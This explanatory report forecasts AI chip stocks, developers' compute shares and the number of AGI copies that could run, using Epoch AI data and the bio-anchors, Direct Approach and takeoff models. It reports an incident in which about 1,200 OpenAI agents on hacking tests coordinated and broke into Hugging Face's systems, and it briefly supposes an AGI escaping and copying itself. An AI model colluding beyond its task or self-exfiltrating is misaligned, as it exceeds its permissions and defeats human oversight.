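# Forecasting compute, algorithmic progress and the number of AI instances around the time of AGI

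## What these forecasts count and the equation they share

An AI instance is one running copy of an AI model. Forecasts of instance numbers estimate how many copies of a human-level AI the available chips could run at once when such a system first exists, and how fast that number would grow afterwards. Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this report means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a human professional can do at a computer.

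The number of AGI instances can be large because a trained model is a file that can be copied. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists lossless copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, since a developer can duplicate a system's code and memory and can start, halt or resume copies as needed. A company with one AGI can therefore run as many copies as its chips allow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called this situation a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

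Economists care about the number of AI instances because a company can double its chips far faster than a country can double its workforce. The number also bears on the pace of AI research, which has few human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's compute today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI took no more compute to run than current models. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The number matters for security too, because people who supervise AI agents or write rules for them need to know whether to plan for thousands or millions. The same paper describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, set to work separately on hacking tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of another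 company, Hugging Face.

### The units

Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does each second. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, instead rates the H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its speed on 16-bit numbers. The two conventions give similar chip counts because halving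 the size of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed. But a forecaster who uses the 16-bit speed for a model that runs on 8-bit numbers will underestimate the chip's speed by about a factor of two.

The H100e measures a chip's theoretical speed. How well a chip runs a model also depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory and exchange data with other chips. In a November 2026 comparison on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page that accounts for these factors, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on H100e could miss much of the growth in capacity.

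Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, a model does arithmetic with its parameters, or weights, which are the values set during training. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. These are called the active parameters, and their number determines how much arithmetic the token requires. A model with a trillion parameters might use 100 billion of them per token.

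### What it costs to train a model and to run it

Training sets a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for the compute each one uses.

To process a token, a model multiplies each active weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the model's error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The total is 6N per token, and for a run on D tokens:

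> Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
>
> Inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it later generates. The model's size cancels when the first formula is divided by the second, so the compute that trained a model on D tokens is enough to generate 3D tokens with it, or 30 trillion in this example. If the training run took 100 days, the same chips, working equally efficiently, could then run about 70,000 copies of the model for another 100 days at 50 tokens a second each.

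Both rules leave out the compute used to look back over earlier text. Kaplan and colleagues had a mathematical term for it but dropped it from their training estimate because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. In a model of their standard shape, the extra compute as a fraction of 2N is the length of the text divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). With a width of 10,000, a text of 1,000 tokens adds less than 1 percent. A text of 120,000 tokens doubles the compute, and an agent can easily accumulate that much text over hours of work. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, keeps the factor of 6 but includes the text length in the formula.

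Training methods also improve, so reaching the same capability takes fewer FLOP each year. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some base year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP using methods three times as efficient as the base year's counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

### The equation

Nearly all the forecasts divide the compute available for running models by the compute that one copy takes up. Written out:

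> Instances = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × share used for inference × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per instance)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it delivers in practice. It is low for inference. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 percent in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), whereas Dean assumes 40 percent for training.

For example, a developer might have a million H100e and use half of them to run models at 10 percent utilisation. Each H100e provides 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so half a million provide 10²¹ FLOP/s, of which 10²⁰ is useful work. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and an instance generating 50 tokens a second uses 10¹³ FLOP/s. Dividing 10²⁰ by 10¹³ gives 10 million instances.

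The chip numbers here are realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1 million H100e for Meta's frontier lab and 1.74 million for OpenAI, which split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research that year. The toy case does not show that a model of this size could be an AGI.

Every term multiplies or divides the rest, so errors compound. A forecaster who is three times too high on each of three terms in the top line ends up 27 times too high. Some terms also depend on choices. "Chips" could mean one company's or the whole world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, so a count for the whole world would be roughly seven to ten times a count for OpenAI. Managers choose the inference share, and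 they can redirect compute quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), when the company restricted work on its newest class of models in August 2026, its researchers shifted compute to other models and made up about 85 percent of the drop within a week.

Some forecasts rearrange the equation. Chan and colleagues leave out instances and divide the tokens a developer can generate in a day, about 10¹³, by the tokens that a day of research takes, about 5 × 10⁵. That gives 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin either way. Others divide the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Epoch AI also used this method and found that, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 was equivalent to around 100,000 workers, compared with 7 million from counting tokens.

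The same formula gives the growth in the number of instances, because the yearly growth factors of its terms multiply. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, each instance that can run today would become 10 billion in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate much faster growth, with 25 times as many instances after one year. Both calculations hold the model's capability fixed. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, a developer could use the same gains for a smarter model instead, and the number of instances would then grow more slowly or even fall.

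### Three different counts

Published figures for "the number of AIs" refer to at least three different quantities. The toy developer's chips produce about 43 trillion tokens a day, and the three counts of that output differ widely.

| Count | Calculation | Toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent instances | Sessions running at one moment | 10 million |
| Instances weighted by speed and hours | Tokens per day ÷ tokens a person thinks in a workday | 180 million |
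| Human-equivalent workers | Tokens per day ÷ tokens the AI needs to do a person's workday of tasks | 5 to 54 million |

The number of concurrent instances is the simplest count and the least informative. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 essay, uses this count when it estimates that an AGI's training hardware could run millions of copies. But the number depends on how fast each copy runs. If the toy instances are slowed to 25 tokens a second, the equation gives 20 million of them, which together produce as much text as before.

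The second count corrects for that. Epoch AI takes human thought to run at about 380 words a minute, which is some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. An instance at 50 tokens a second is six times as fast and works three times the hours, so each one counts eighteen times. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 shows how much this can matter: a million copies, each at 50 times human thinking speed, are 50 million by speed alone. (Dean's human thinks 10 words a second, where Epoch AI's manages little more than six, so even the multiples of human speed in different forecasts are not comparable.)

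Some figures count the hours agents run without adjusting for their speed. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1 percent of users regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day by June 2026, the equivalent of two or three agents working around the clock.

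The third count measures how much work gets done, which the others don't. It requires knowing how many tokens the AI uses to finish a job that takes a person a known time. Epoch AI drew on software tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour workday, which is several times the number of tokens a person thinks in that time. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million for OpenAI is a count of this kind. It blends this token rate with the one from thinking speed, and its 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. It covers only tasks that the AI can already do.

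OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays do not mean that the company has gained three researchers for each one it employs, because people there still set the priorities and judge the results. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a stricter test based on results. They count AI research effort as equal to human effort when it adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

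### How the definition of AGI sets the date

The equation has no term for the date, but the chips and the model both depend on it. The forecaster picks the date by deciding what counts as AGI. Genewein and colleagues require AI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar than doing nearly all of a professional's computer work, so AI should meet it sooner, when fewer chips exist.

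OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, by September 2026. It is aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, the company would have eight times as many H100e at the second milestone as at the first, and could run eight times as many copies of any given model. But the full researcher may well be a bigger model or need more tokens for each task, and either would make the increase in copies smaller.

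## Projecting the stock of AI chips and the share one developer can use

The number of chips in the equation comes from estimates of how many AI chips the world will have on the chosen date and what fraction of them one developer can use.

### Stock and sales

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that this total tripled during the year. That implies they sold about 13 million H100e in 2025 alone.

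A forecaster extending that total will find two published growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A later analysis by Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The higher rate describes a stock, meaning everything sold so far, and the lower one a flow, meaning what chipmakers sell in a given period. Addition links them:

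> Stock at the end of a year = stock at the start + sales during the year

In 2025 sales were twice the opening stock, so the stock tripled. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 33 million H100e in 2026, only 1.7 times the opening stock of 20 million, so the stock will grow 2.7-fold that year and 2.6-fold in 2027. The stock's growth will keep falling toward that of sales, because the stock grows only through sales.

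| Assumption | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 20 million | 66 million | 218 million |
| Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 20 million | 53 million | 137 million |

The two projections differ by a factor of 1.6 at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030 the factor would be 3.6.

The lower projection has better support. The 3.3-fold rate covers 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Luke Emberson says in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI also fitted the 3.3-fold rate to quarterly sales. The two rates therefore partly measure the same thing over different periods. More recent data also support the lower projection. Epoch AI found that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the past year, which is close to the 2.7-fold growth that the sales trend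 implies for 2026.

Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but it cannot distinguish a slowdown from a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. However, Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the compute it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

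Chips also take time to install. If the delay between sale and use is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it is two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The delay from sale to use may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a one-quarter delay lowers the projection for the end of 2027 from 137 million to about 109 million, and a two-quarter delay lowers it to about 86 million.

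Cumulative sales include chips that their owners have since retired. At the present growth rate, this hardly matters, because chips more than four years old would make up less than 3 percent of the total. If sales growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, they would eventually make up 35 percent, and a forecaster would have to subtract them.

### Projecting from spending

Extending a sales trend assumes that somebody will keep paying for the chips. To check that assumption, forecasters can start from capital expenditure, or capex, which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings:

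> New H100e per year = AI capex × H100e per dollar

The hyperscalers, a handful of very large cloud and internet companies, have raised capital spending by about 70 percent a year. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold annual growth in sales, measured in H100 equivalents, which would bring the stock to about 115 million at the end of 2027.

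The 30 percent figure is the less reliable of the two. In 2025 the hyperscalers' capex rose about 70 percent, yet Epoch AI estimates that new installed compute grew 2.7-fold. A forecast based on the historical rate would have been too low, either because chips improved faster than usual or because companies spent a larger share of their capex on them.

Prices give a second check on these projections. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, cost $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 per H100e including buildings. The world's AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which would buy 20 million H100e at that price. The sales trend implies 33 million, so the price would have to fall to $30,000. Newer chips could make that possible. For the stock to grow 3.3-fold, the world would have to buy 46 million new H100e in 2026 at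 about $22,000 each, which is much harder to believe.

Some hyperscaler capex buys no compute in the year it is spent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the total at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and notes that part of it goes to data centre leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems.

Spending growth may also slow. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects capex to rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028 (Dwarkesh Patel, *Dylan Patel*, 2026). Doubling in two years means growing about 41 percent a year. If spending grows at that rate from 2027, the stock reaches about 104 million H100e by the end of that year.

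### Projecting from the scarcest input

Money cannot buy chips that nobody can make. The bottleneck method works out how many chips each physical input would allow and takes the lowest answer:

> Chips per year = the smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ amount each chip needs)

If memory makers could supply 80 million memory stacks and each chip used eight, memory would limit production to 10 million chips, even if factories could make more processors.

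A March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. HBM consists of memory chips stacked so that the processor can read from them very quickly, and advanced packaging joins this memory to the processor.

Memory was still in short supply at the end of 2026. Android Authority reported in December that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. AI companies can gain at most one more doubling by taking memory from phones and computers. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would use up that doubling in about nine months. Further growth would then require memory makers to expand output or chip designers to get more computing out of each unit of memory.

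Electric power is easier to check with public figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that a GB200, a recent Nvidia chip, draws about 2,090 watts with its share of the surrounding equipment and provides 2.53 H100e. If every new chip were that efficient, a stock of 137 million H100e would draw nearly 120 gigawatts, compared with about 21 gigawatts for the chips sold by the end of 2025. A stock of 218 million would draw about 185 gigawatts. Cooling and other losses would raise these figures, and more efficient chips would lower them. Even the lower projection would require roughly 100 gigawatts of additional power within two years.

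Construction has not yet slowed the largest projects. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. But sites with a large power connection, permits and equipment are scarce. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread one programme across five sites so that several builders could work in parallel.

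The bottleneck method suits forecasts of a year or two, when the factories and power connections that matter are already under construction. Over longer periods its forecasts tend to be too low, because shortages raise prices, which leads suppliers to expand.

### Whether investors will keep paying

The hyperscalers paid for most of the early buildout from their own income. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Further growth would then depend on borrowing or spending savings.

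Lenders were willing to finance AI compute in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's programme of data centres and chips. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment.

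Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, but the case supports a narrower conclusion. Investors lent most of the money relying on a guarantee from Broadcom, and Google gave similar support for the data centres, so the arrangement can grow only as far as lenders trust the guarantors. It was also made before AI shares fell. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible obstacles to data centre construction.

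Such a fall in share prices affects the chip stock slowly. Anthropic's lenders release their money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Companies were also still making deals in the autumn. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported a larger guarantee in November and a rise in Anthropic's compute costs to 58 percent of its revenue. Lower share prices would therefore reduce companies' orders for late 2027 and 2028 more than the chips they install before then.

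The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. If capex stayed at its 2026 level throughout 2027 and chips became 30 percent more cost-effective, the spending method would give about 88 million H100e sold by the end of 2027. A reasonable range for that date is therefore about 90 to 140 million. Reaching 218 million would require sales to speed up again despite shortages of memory, power and money.

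### How much the leading developers have

Josh You estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 20 to 30 percent of the chips then running. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for the same date in September.

| Developer | May 2026 estimate | September 2026 median and 90% range | Share of 16 million running |
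|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Less than OpenAI | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | 4% |

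The September medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of 16 million. If only 12 million H100e were running, the five would have had about half.

OpenAI's figure is among the firmest because the company disclosed how much power its data centres had: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling. This gives about 900 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025, or 1.74 million in total. As a check, Epoch AI also converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 into chips at market rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

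Anthropic's figure relies on a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Amazon's chips give some independent support for the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that one Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

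For Google and Meta, the uncertainty is how they divide their chips internally. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, but it uses many of them to select the posts and ads its users see.

Cloud companies also use chips to run a developer's models for their own customers. Microsoft's chips running OpenAI models may add as much as about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. OpenAI cannot move those chips to research, so an estimate of its research capacity should exclude them. A count of instances should include them because they run copies of OpenAI's models.

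### When developers run out of room to grow

The largest developers' share of the world's AI compute has been growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

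Developers can increase their compute faster than the world total only until they hold most of it. In You's example, two developers begin with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and grow 33 percent faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its capex every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

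With chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, developers can't keep increasing their share of the total for as long. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 percent of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If both quadruple their compute every year, they will have 22 percent at the end of 2026, 34 percent at the end of 2027 and 54 percent at the end of 2028. Dylan Patel also expects the two to have most of the world's compute by 2028. He estimates they are getting about a third of the compute coming online in 2026, which would bring them to about a quarter of the total.

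OpenAI's own plans are a little less ambitious, with a forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate, OpenAI would have about 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 14 percent of a world stock of 137 million. If it only kept its 2025 share of the stock, it would have 12 million. If it quadrupled its compute in both years, it would have 28 million. The highest of these three cases is 2.3 times the lowest, while the two projections of the world's stock differ by a factor of only 1.6.

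### Inference, experiments and training

A developer uses only part of its compute to run finished models for users (inference). The rest goes to research and development (R&D), which includes the training runs that produce new models and the experiments that come before them. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and much less went to final training runs. R&D took a larger share of OpenAI's compute that year than in 2025, when compute was split about evenly between R&D and inference.

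Anthropic has shifted its compute spending further towards research, even as its revenue has grown rapidly. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that the company's 2025 compute costs were $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, a 60 to 40 split. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

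In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how it uses its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute allocation, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the company's agents. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

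Both percentages are fractions of R&D compute, so neither can be used directly as the inference share in the equation. If R&D uses about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, AI-driven research uses about 8 percent of the total. A developer that wanted many more AI researchers would have to divert chips from serving customers or from the experiments those researchers need.

A fair assumption is that a developer will use 30 to 50 percent of its compute for inference if it keeps allocating compute as in 2025 and 2026. Of the 12 to 28 million H100e above, that is roughly 4 to 14 million at the end of 2027. If the developer stopped all other work to run its AGI, it could use two to three times as many.

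Regulation could also change the split. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by making companies move compute out of research that improves capabilities. In their illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, which would let the same chips run 2.7 times as many instances for customers.

### One developer's chips or the world's

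Forecasters disagree about whether to multiply the stock of AI chips by one developer's share. Some count only the copies that could run on the cluster that trained the AGI. Others divide most of the world's compute by the amount one copy needs.

The argument for estimating from the training cluster is that a developer could not quickly get much more compute. Its competitors would also be buying chips, and cloud companies would have promised theirs to other customers under long contracts. A government might forbid the developer to run the model on machines it did not control. If several developers reached AGI at about the same time, forecasters could multiply the count by two or three.

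Forecasters who count all the world's compute reply that such limits would last a few months at most. A company with an AGI that could do any remote job would earn far more from each chip than other customers could, so it could outbid them and use the profits to rent more chips. A second company with an AGI would push up the price, but the chips would run AGIs whichever company rented them. AGIs might also spread to more chips without relying on the original developer's budget, if thieves stole the weights, the AGI escaped and copied itself, or other developers caught up.

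Estimating one developer's AGI instances from its training cluster alone gives too low a count, because all of its other chips could run an AGI too. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for things other than final training runs, and it also had a large fleet of chips serving customers.

There is already good evidence of outbidding. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. The deal also includes part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent during the year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of compute, which costs $10 million to $15 million.

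Yet a company able to pay several times the going rate had only a modest share of the world's chips, partly because of contracts. Anthropic's chip leases run for five years, and Fluidstack's lease on at least one of the data centres runs for ten. Customers often sign before construction starts, so many of next year's chips already have a user. Chips under contract can still be transferred if the current user agrees, as xAI did when it decided to rent out Colossus 1.

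An AGI's owner could gain compute faster by obtaining new chips than through old contracts. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest year make up 60 percent of the stock, so an owner that obtained every new chip for a year would hold most of the world's compute, even if everyone else kept the chips they had. Some of the new chips would already have buyers, so reaching a majority would probably take longer than a year.

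Stolen or escaped copies of a model would not have access to the whole stock either. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. A few companies and one government could therefore keep such copies off most of the chips if they detected them.

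The share of the world's AI chips to assume when counting AGI instances depends on how long after the first AGI the count applies. For the first months, the best choice is the developer's whole fleet, perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's stock. If all five leading developers had an AGI, the share would be closer to 40 percent. A count for two or more years later should use most of the world's compute, unless governments restrict who may run such systems.

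## Choosing the date of the count: training runs and the compute AGI might need

The number of AGI instances depends on when AGI arrives, because the stock of chips is growing quickly. If chip sales follow their trend, an AGI that arrives at the end of 2027 would have 2.6 times as many chips to run on as one that arrives a year earlier. Some forecasters simply pick a date, while others estimate how much compute it would take to train an AGI and then work out when developers will be able to use that much.

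### Estimating the requirement from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written while she was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based its estimate on biology. Its target was a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. This target is defined by impact rather than ability, but forecasters also use her method for AGI.

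Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. We know from the brain that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, but it is unclear which part of the brain's history counts as training. She therefore used six "biological anchors" and gave each a weight, as Epoch AI explains in a 2022 summary.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
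|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
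| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor is too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied a substantial chance that the compute used to train AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019, would already have been enough.

The neural network anchors start from a model that does about as many operations per second of experience as a brain. Scaling laws give how many training examples a model of that size needs. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait months. Longer horizons mean more experience per example and so more compute. Cotra considered the length of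 the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

To get a date, she projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a developer can afford the required compute that year. It came to about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that effective compute has since grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she expected.

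### Estimating the requirement from scaling laws

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the compute requirement from language models instead. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes, like the Turing test, that a model is at least as competent as a human professional if an expert cannot tell their work apart.

The calculation starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Researchers have fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

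> Loss = floor + a ÷ N^0.34 + b ÷ D^0.28

No model can get below the floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Their sum is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about whether a human or the model wrote a text. If the sum is 0.01, this judge needs roughly 200 tokens to be 90 percent sure. A human judge who needs 50 times as much text would need about 10,000 tokens, nearly twice the length of an average scientific paper. A model that reached this level could write whole papers that experts would struggle to tell from human ones.

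The method gives an upper bound on the compute needed, since a developer may find an easier route to competence than imitating people this closely. For example, a Go program can beat every human even though its play is easy to tell apart from a human's.

The bound is very uncertain, however. Under this formula, a model needs about 3 million times the training compute to make the judge read ten times as much text. In an internal poll, Epoch AI staff's estimates of the slowdown of human judges ranged from about 10 to 290, which alone changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow the range, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop once they are 90 percent sure who or what wrote it.

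Epoch AI combined the Direct Approach with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. Its median date for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80 percent interval from 2025 to 2084. That median is about two decades earlier than Cotra's, partly because Epoch AI started from algorithms that improve 2.5-fold a year, whereas Cotra's assumption works out at 1.3- to 1.4-fold.

### Adding AI that automates part of the work

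AI systems weaker than AGI will do some of the research that leads to it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built this into a model of the effective compute in the largest training run:

> Effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. The plausible range is from 10 times to 100 million times. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years, but AI would speed up research along the way. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that automating 20 percent of the tasks in AI research would make it 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 percent,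 1.8 times as fast. Across many simulations with different inputs, the median time from 20 percent to full automation was about three years.

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute AGI might need, but the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043. Part of the change comes from automation, and the model also allows higher spending on the largest training run.

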